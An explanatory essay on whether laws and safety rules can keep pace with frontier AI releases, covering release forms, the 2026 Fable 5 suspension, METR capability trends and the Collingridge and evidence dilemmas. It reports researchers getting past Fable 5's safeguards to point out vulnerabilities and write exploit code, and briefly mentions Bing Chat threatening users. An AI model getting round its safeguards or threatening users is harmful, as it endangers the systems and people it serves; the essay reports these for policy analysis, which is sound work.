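# Can laws and safety rules match the rapid public release of advanced AI models?

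## How advanced models are released, who checks them, and what matching would mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write software, draft a contract and search a program for security holes, so it doesn't fall under a single regulator the way a drug or an aircraft does. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading ones release a more capable model every few months. In the United States and Britain, the company largely decides when a model is safe enough for the public. Legislatures have begun to write rules about that decision, but a law usually takes years to draft, pass and bring into force.

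### One release, step by step

The developer first feeds a neural network huge quantities of text and other data, and a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. The developer's staff then measure what the model can do in areas where misuse would do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. They also "red-team" it, which means attacking its safeguards as a hostile user would. Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find one.

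By this point the company's own staff may be using the model to write code and do research. A rule that applies only from public release doesn't cover this period, even though the model can already damage systems and a thief can steal its weights.

Some developers also voluntarily let a government body test the model before launch. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), a small office in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this testing.

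Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the later steps and is unusually well documented, because the company and the US government publicly fell out over it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testing groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic then released one underlying model as two products. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests) that Anthropic deliberately set to refuse many harmless requests too. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. With a launch like this, a developer normally publishes a safety report, often called a "system card",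 which gives test results and known weaknesses.

That was on June 9. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It trained a new classifier that, according to the company's figures in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

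Anthropic also says that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities, which would make the alarm look excessive. That claim deserves some caution because the company is a party to the dispute. The dates are not disputed, though, and they are a problem for any rule that requires only one inspection, on launch day, because that inspection would have covered a version of Fable 5 that lasted three days.

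### Forms of release

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 only because the model ran on computers it controlled. Not every release works like that. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats release as a scale from fully closed to fully open, with several levels in between.

Most people use a model through an app. Businesses more often use a paid interface, or API, that lets their own software send requests to the model on the developer's computers. Either way, the developer keeps the weights, so it can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or cut off a customer. Specialists call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

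In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and widens access as evidence of safety comes in. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, this way in 2019, putting out four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that while few people have the model, a flaw does less damage and the developer can still update or shut down every copy. Governments can also influence who gets access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government.

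With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users gain independence from the developer and researchers can study the model directly, but nobody can recall it. A staged release can also become an open one by accident. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A rule about a hosted model can still work after launch, because the developer can switch the model off and change its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For open weights, lawmakers have to apply the rule before the upload or enforce it against users.

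### Four kinds of rule

"Regulation" is a loose word for several different things, and they move at very different speeds.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. Statutes are slow to make and change. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act goes further than the laws in California and New York because it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

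A government department or regulator makes an agency rule under powers that a statute has already granted, and can do so very quickly. The Commerce Department used its existing power to license exports when it acted against Fable 5, though it did so through a letter to one company, not a general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. A presidential executive order mostly instructs the government's own departments and doesn't by itself bind a company.

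A standard is a technical document on how to do something properly, such as testing a model or grading a security flaw. Following it is voluntary unless a statute, an agency or a contract requires it. AI has too few standards. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to grade a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that governments therefore had no agreed point at which to act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

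On September 29, 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a commitment at the White House to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee read the auditors' findings. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

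Voluntary company practices do sometimes become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared nine statutes, bills and voluntary codes. The American state bills that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did, while the more demanding bills stalled.

### What is compulsory at the end of 2026

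No US federal statute requires developers to have frontier models checked before release. Under a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Section 3(c) bars using the order's release provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The binding duties come from states. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

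The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. However, CSIS notes that the company may do the evaluation itself. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties.

Britain has no statute that requires developers to give their models to the AI Security Institute. The institute helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, but by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly unwilling to give it their newest models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

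Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment deals largely with what the service might write or show, and the requirement doesn't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Testing for dangers such as weapons assistance has been mostly voluntary.

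### Three tests of a match

A rule matches the release of advanced models if it does well on timing, fit and enforcement. Matching shouldn't require a new statute for every model, because many models need no new rule and passing a statute for each would be a poor use of a parliament's time.

A rule meets the timing test if its duties start before the harm is widespread, and they can start long after the rule is signed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois governor signed the act in July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits start only on January 1, 2028. That is almost 18 months after signing. A rule that arrives two years after a model's launch can still be on time if little has gone wrong by then.

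**Do the rules fit what current models do?** Lawmakers often have to use a stand-in for danger, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. Several American state laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above that threshold. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that April. Epoch works from outside estimates, so Mythos may still be above the threshold. Anthropic knows its own figures, but a regulator relying on public information could not have told whether Mythos was above it.

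Enforcement depends on both detecting breaches and punishing them. The Illinois act is fairly strong on detection, since an outsider will inspect compliance every year, but its penalties are weaker. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026), so the largest first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

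The September accord is weaker on both counts. Companies appear free to pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed. Outsiders can't see much of the federal testing scheme either. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would show its framework only to participating companies. Officials later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

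A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a country bans chatbots from telling users how to break into a bank's computers, and the ban takes effect a year before anyone has robbed a bank with AI. The ban passes on timing. But by then, instead of asking for instructions, users give a model a goal through a paid interface, and the model carries out the break-in itself. The ban fails on fit because it covers only chatbot answers. It also fails on enforcement, because parliament gave no agency the right to see developers' records and set no fine. A short amendment could fix the wording, but finding and training inspectors who understand the models would take much longer.

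The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had nearly the opposite profile. It took effect three days after launch, before any harm that the company knew of, and Anthropic complied the same day. Its fit was doubtful, because it restricted foreigners when the worry was a technique that an American could use as easily as anyone else. Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to lay down a transparent and fair way of doing so. Timing, fit and enforcement don't cover that objection, and a rule could do well on all three and still be arbitrary or far too expensive.

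## The argument that law falls behind exponential growth in capability

People have complained for centuries that law trails technology, but the version of this argument that now dominates debates about AI is fairly recent. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the business writer Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. In 2011, the American law professor Gary Marchant and his co-editors called this the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant had fields such as robotics and biotechnology in mind. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), suggests that AI would probably top the list today. Marchant also thought that legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower at adjusting, which would widen the gap further.

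*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, sorts the ways law can fall behind technology into four kinds. There may be no rule for the new conduct. A rule may exist but it is unclear whether it applies, as when a traffic code refers to "the driver" and a computer is steering. A rule may also cover too much or too little, or it may become pointless because the thing it governs has disappeared. A missing rule may well need a statute, but a court can often clarify a doubtful word in one judgment. Counting missing AI statutes, a common way to measure the gap between law and technology, therefore overstates it.

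Applied to frontier models, the argument goes like this:

1. Capability grows exponentially, which means that it doubles in a roughly fixed time.
2. Making a law takes about as long as it always did.
3. Drafters fit a rule to the technology they can see.
4. So rules are out of date when they arrive, and by a growing margin.

The words "by a growing margin" need more support than the premises give them. If the doubling time and the lawmaking time both hold steady, every law arrives the same number of doublings late. A law that takes two doublings to pass will meet models four times as capable as the ones its drafters saw, and so will the next law. For the margin to grow, capability has to speed up or lawmaking has to slow down. (Or one can measure the gap in absolute terms, since going from 10 hours to 40 is a bigger step than going from 1 to 4.)

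### How fast capability grows

Most of the evidence for exponential growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. A model then tries each task six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group explains how it fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time that people needed. If a task takes a skilled person time t, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

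p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

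When METR first published the trend in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. Growth then sped up. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the increase over the previous nine months at about sixfold, or one doubling every three and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

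Those two endpoints alone imply a doubling time slightly above four months. This needn't match the fitted trend, because METR changed the tasks in between, but the difference is a reason not to trust the fitted doubling time to the decimal place. Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The slope of the trend is more certain than any single estimate because the data range from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours.

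METR also looked for a speed-up inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real.

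According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI's own help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck to more of this over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The industry-wide figure of 1.4 matters more to the pacing argument than the figure for one company, since a law applies to every developer. It still indicates acceleration, as does the fall in the doubling time from seven months to less than four, so for now the evidence supports the claim that capability is pulling further ahead of law.

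### What happens during the lag

Let D be the doubling time of the time horizon in months, and let L be the regulatory lag, the number of months between a new capability or harm and the date when a binding rule about it applies. During the lag, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Lag (L) | Growth if D = 7 months | Growth if D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 3.3 times | about 10 times |
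| 18 months | about 6 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | about 11 times | about 100 times |

The middle row is close to the wait in Illinois between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty.

Only the ratio of L to D matters. When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, a legislature that used to take 24 months has to finish in a little over 12 to face the same growth in capability as before. Because the ratio is an exponent, small changes in the doubling time also change the result a lot. With a doubling time of 4 months instead of 3.6, capability grows 64 times over two years instead of about a hundred, and METR's measurements can't firmly rule out either doubling time. The hundredfold figure is better read as "somewhere in the tens, or about a hundred, if the trend holds". The trend has already changed speed once within two years and may do so again, in either direction.

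*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the lag into the time before a technology's effects become visible, the time institutions then take to respond, and the time before help reaches the people affected. Speeches and early consultations don't count as a response, which must do something of substance, such as changing an enforceable obligation or opening a formal review. The paper is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but its analysis also applies to software.

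The growth factors for these periods multiply, because the periods add up in the exponent. Suppose a government takes six months to notice a problem and 18 months to legislate. At the faster doubling time, horizons grow about 3.2 times in the first period and 32 times in the second, which gives the hundredfold growth in the table. Noticing the problem three months sooner therefore helps exactly as much as legislating three months faster. Noticing sooner is probably also easier, because lawmakers can agree that companies must report incidents well before they agree on what to do about them.

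Measurement takes time as well. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't have the staff to cover them all. In 2026 its public page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no figure.

### A longer time horizon is not a measure of harm

The table should not be read as a forecast of danger. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire uses a doubling time of four months to predict that the best models will be "250 times more capable" by the 2028 election. The arithmetic is fine, since eight doublings make 256, but a model that can do software tasks 250 times as long isn't 250 times as capable in any sense that a lawmaker could use. Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that saying how many times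 better one model is than another requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as a degree Celsius is, and no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

METR gives similar warnings about its own numbers. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model works by looking at a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and need more human labor to fix. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

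The horizon leaves out things that affect harm, such as who has access to the model, which safeguards it has and how well potential victims have defended themselves. Harm also tends to arrive in jumps. A model that can carry out only nine-tenths of a bank break-in cannot steal anything, so the small improvement that lets it finish may matter more than several earlier doublings. The formula can therefore understate a danger as well as exaggerate one. For example, the horizon is based on a 50% success rate. METR points out that some work needs a rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, and a hospital would presumably want at least that, but 50% is plenty for a criminal who can attack a thousand companies and needs to get into only a few.

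One objection to this argument is that law has to keep up with the use of AI and the damage it does, and both may grow much more slowly than capability. Liu notes that robots need capital, safety certification, integration into a site and redesigned workflows before they change anything. Even for software, adoption has a limit. Long's *AI v. the Law* cites Stanford figures showing that the share of survey respondents whose organizations used generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. That share slightly more than doubled in a year, but it can't double again because it can't exceed 100%.

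The reply is that some harms can occur before AI is widely adopted. Employers have to change how they work before AI displaces many of their staff, which gives lawmakers time to watch, but a cyberattack needs only one capable user and a weak target. Software also spreads quickly once it is ready. According to Emborg, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, when hardly any business could have built the model into its work. The objection is therefore sound for labor markets and most ordinary commercial uses, but weak for the misuse that frontier laws mainly address, because lawmakers there have to account for what the most dangerous users can do rather than how the average user behaves.

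### How long lawmaking takes, and why

The premise that lawmaking time is roughly constant has less evidence than the premise about capability. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tries to supply some. It covers all AI-related bills introduced in the United States from 2017 to 2025 and finds that only 4.23% reached any terminal outcome. Stalling was associated with committees setting bills aside ("pigeonholing"), the difficulty of coordinating several sponsors, and lawmakers' lack of technical expertise.

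The 4.23% figure measures how many bills finish, but the pacing argument depends on how long they take. The low rate also may not be unique to AI, since only a few percent of all bills have become law in recent Congresses. Members introduce many bills to make a point or stake a claim, and several bills may cover the same ground, so when one passes the others die. The failure of a bad bill isn't a delay either. However, if "terminal" includes vetoes and defeats as well as enactments, the share that became law is even lower than 4.23%.

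The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts for an article of September 27, 2026. The newspaper concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. A British member of Parliament told it that governments think in years, not weeks or months. These interviews can explain why bills stall, but they can't establish that the gap is among the widest ever, because that would require measuring earlier gaps.

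State records suggest that legislative output varies widely. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) found that American states adopted 10 of 47 AI bills in 2019 and one in 2020. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that they enacted 14 of 191 in 2023. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a rise from a single state AI law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. These counts come from different trackers, which may define "AI bill" differently, and very few of the laws concern frontier models. Still, the drop in the adoption rate from about 21% in 2019 to about 2% in 2020 seems to reflect politics more than a fixed property of legislatures.

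Political delay can't show that law *must* fall behind, because politicians choose it. A rough way to tell whether a delay is structural instead is to ask whether it would remain if a solid majority wanted the law.

Regulating AI well takes time. Legislators depend on a few companies for knowledge of what the models can do, and Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard, in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warn that relying on these self-interested experts is dangerous. They want governments to build up their own understanding before they regulate, which is sensible but slow. Enforcers also need staff. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the EU appointed its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, about two years after adopting the AI Act. Companies need time to prepare too, so that they aren't punished for breaking rules they had no chance to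 follow.

Other delays would disappear if enough politicians wanted to act. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who come from different parties, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later the bill had not advanced, and the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said that a vote on AI legislation would probably not come until the following year. Congress had a text, but it lacked enough members who wanted to pass it and a president who wanted to sign it. President Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) traces this stance to the start of the administration, when it reversed President Biden's executive order on AI.

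Europe's hesitation is also partly political. EU commissioners have been asking whether tougher rules would carry economic costs if nobody else followed. Legislators had already passed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, but the EU chose to delay some of them. Liu lists the delayed duties as starting in December 2027 and August 2028.

Pigeonholing is partly structural, because procedure lets a committee chair ignore a bill, and partly political, because the chair decides which bills to ignore.

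On this evidence, most of the American federal delay in 2026 was political. Defenders of the pacing argument can accept this but still argue that legislators tend to find the will to act late, after something has gone wrong, and that a law passed in a hurry may be narrow or badly aimed. Some AI laws have passed quickly, and some of those did follow a visible harm. Defenders can add that nobody should plan on a majority that doesn't exist. These are fair points about what to expect from legislatures, but they don't show that delay is built into lawmaking. If a willing legislature could cut the whole lag to six months, time horizons would still grow about threefold in that time. A rule with any slack could cope with that, but a hundredfold change would strain almost any rule that depends on the details of the technology.

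### Rules that don't depend on the technology

The last weak point in the argument is how much a rule depends on such details. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of a draft that became outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators were still arguing over frontier models in the final weeks of talks in December 2023, as Emborg describes.

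However, the drafters did add duties for general-purpose models before the EU adopted the Act. For those duties, the relevant lag runs from the last serious amendment. Measuring from the 2021 proposal adds more than two and a half years in which the drafters could still change the text.

Some rules also become outdated faster than others. The Illinois audit duty does not become outdated when models move from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks, though the auditors will need new skills. The threshold of 10^26 training operations can, because better training methods can break the link between computation and danger. Definitions and lists of required tests have the same weakness. The pacing argument is strongest against these specific provisions, and one response is to write rules that lawmakers can adjust.

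General law goes further and doesn't mention the technology at all. Under the law of negligence, someone who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that results. Fraud law covers deceiving people for gain, whatever tool is used. Product liability makes manufacturers answer for defective products, in many cases without proof that they were careless. Swindling someone with a voice cloned by a 2026 model is fraud, just as swindling them with a forged letter was in 1926. Rules like these apply to a new model from the day it launches, without parliament having to update them. Liu makes the related point about existing safety law and standards that a lag in governance doesn't mean there are no rules.

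American courts have been handling such claims for some time. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) found cases about both predictive and generative AI in federal courts across the country, and suggested that these cases could matter a good deal while Congress was in gridlock. By then, the cases had not changed the law much.

A general duty still needs technical content before anyone can apply it. In the United States, for example, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups such as races and sexes. It covers hiring tools that use AI, but it doesn't define a fair test. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains that employers rely on federal guidelines from 1978 for that. Officials wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, and they fit AI systems badly.

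"Reasonable care" in releasing a frontier model has a wider version of the same gap. A judge would have to decide which dangers a careful developer would have tested for, and how hard it should have tried to break its own safeguards. Without agreed standards, the judge may rely on what other developers do, which lets the industry set its own standard. Long also says that enforcers are short of capacity and have to find spammers and deepfake fraudsters who are hard to identify. Even a law that covers these scams from the day they happen does little if investigators can handle only a small fraction of them.

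Negligence and product liability are also limited when the harm is very large. An injured person must usually show that the developer's failure caused the damage, which is hard if the attacker combined several models or ran one with open weights on a private machine. The prospect of a lawsuit makes developers more careful before launch, but it gives them no added reason to guard against losses larger than they could pay. If a model helped someone shut down a region's power grid, the losses could exceed the value of the company that built it, and the victims would recover only part of what they lost.

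## Whether to regulate early or late

Courts award damages only after something has gone wrong, so lawmakers who fear a loss too large for anyone to pay have to act before it happens. To do that, they need to know what to forbid. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why they usually don't in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

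Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Decades later the damage was obvious, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it. Politics also makes change harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, describes how groups with a stake in a technology gather around it and then resist limits on it.

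Collingridge assumed that people would make mistakes about new technologies even with better forecasting, so he advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and soon undo what little damage it does. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended keeping several technical options alive, choosing low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, and being wary of projects that need long lead times and specialized infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly on that last point because it needs enormous data centers. He also thought competition between companies or countries makes correction harder, because competitors all try to win along the same path instead of exploring others.

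Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for a kind of pollution that nobody had foreseen. Collingridge's approach therefore requires some of the prediction that he rules out. Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908) and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. This seems right. Lawmakers need a rough idea of how bad a mistake could be, but not a forecast of everything AI will do.

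### Why a faster legislature would not be enough

Faster lawmaking would reduce the pacing problem but not the information problem, because legislators would still have to decide what to put in the law. The dilemma is therefore distinct from the pacing problem, though some writers treat them as the same. Even if legislators could have passed a law on Fable 5 on the morning of June 9, 2026, they could not have named the technique that Amazon's researchers used against the model, a technique that Anthropic had not blocked despite thousands of hours of testing.

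Regulating faster would not fix thresholds based on training computation either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now also improve models by letting them use more computation while working out an answer, and that such thresholds don't count this computation.

China moved early, issuing rules on "deep synthesis" on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rules required providers to disclose and label synthetic content. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, considers them a striking case of rapid obsolescence, and by August 15, 2023, China had separate measures for generative AI in force. "Obsolete" is a bit harsh, since a duty to label synthetic content makes as much sense after ChatGPT as before, but the drafters had not foreseen which services would matter most.

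Control is still possible despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience, mainly with environmental and safety risks, and finds many successes. Governments did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where competent organizations ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of safety. They had more trouble with new causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

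Frontier AI fits that last description almost perfectly, but some of its harms are familiar. A government can require a power company to fix holes in its software without understanding the model that might find them. In one of the article's success stories, regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they started cleaning them up. The article cautions that catching up like this works only if the damage builds gradually and people can reverse it.

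### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI policymakers' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may lock in rules that don't work or even do harm, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed to AI's risks. Over 100 experts contributed to their report, which grew out of a 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

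Evidence arrives slowly partly because tests miss some problems. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did.

The other reason is that developers know things outsiders don't, such as what data they used and which safety problems came up during development. Better science would improve the tests but wouldn't give a regulator access to a company's internal records. Even good evidence may not lead to action, because companies compete on speed and the harm can fall on other people.

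In July 2026 a 40-member panel of experts described the same dilemma in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two reports aren't quite independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier one and co-chairs the panel. The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and codes of ethics, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work. Lawmakers therefore lack evidence about the remedies as well as the dangers.

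The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to better tests, incident reports and tracking of models after release. Its mandate doesn't allow it to tell governments what to do, but at the launch UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported. That was a political judgment, because the dilemma by itself doesn't favor acting now over waiting. Governments that want the panel's first comprehensive report before deciding will have to wait until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

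### How much evidence is enough

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" AI policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the existing evidence is a biased sample because companies choose what to disclose. When users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. There is also no data on unprecedented harms until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes made it easier for engineers to disregard safety warnings.

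They also point out that many AI researchers work for, or have taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect, and that the tobacco industry delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. People outside the companies also have agendas. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows the options toward a policy they favor, from "honest brokers", who cite evidence that widens the options.

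Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because reporting requirements give governments the evidence they lack. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

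In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in the journal Science. Their position is closer to Casper's than the 2024 quarrel suggests, because both groups want governments to demand more information now, before the dangers are proven. Bommasani's group notes that fields disagree about what counts as credible evidence. Health policy generally relies on randomized trials or observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The group acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty. It also wants policy to produce evidence, through testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

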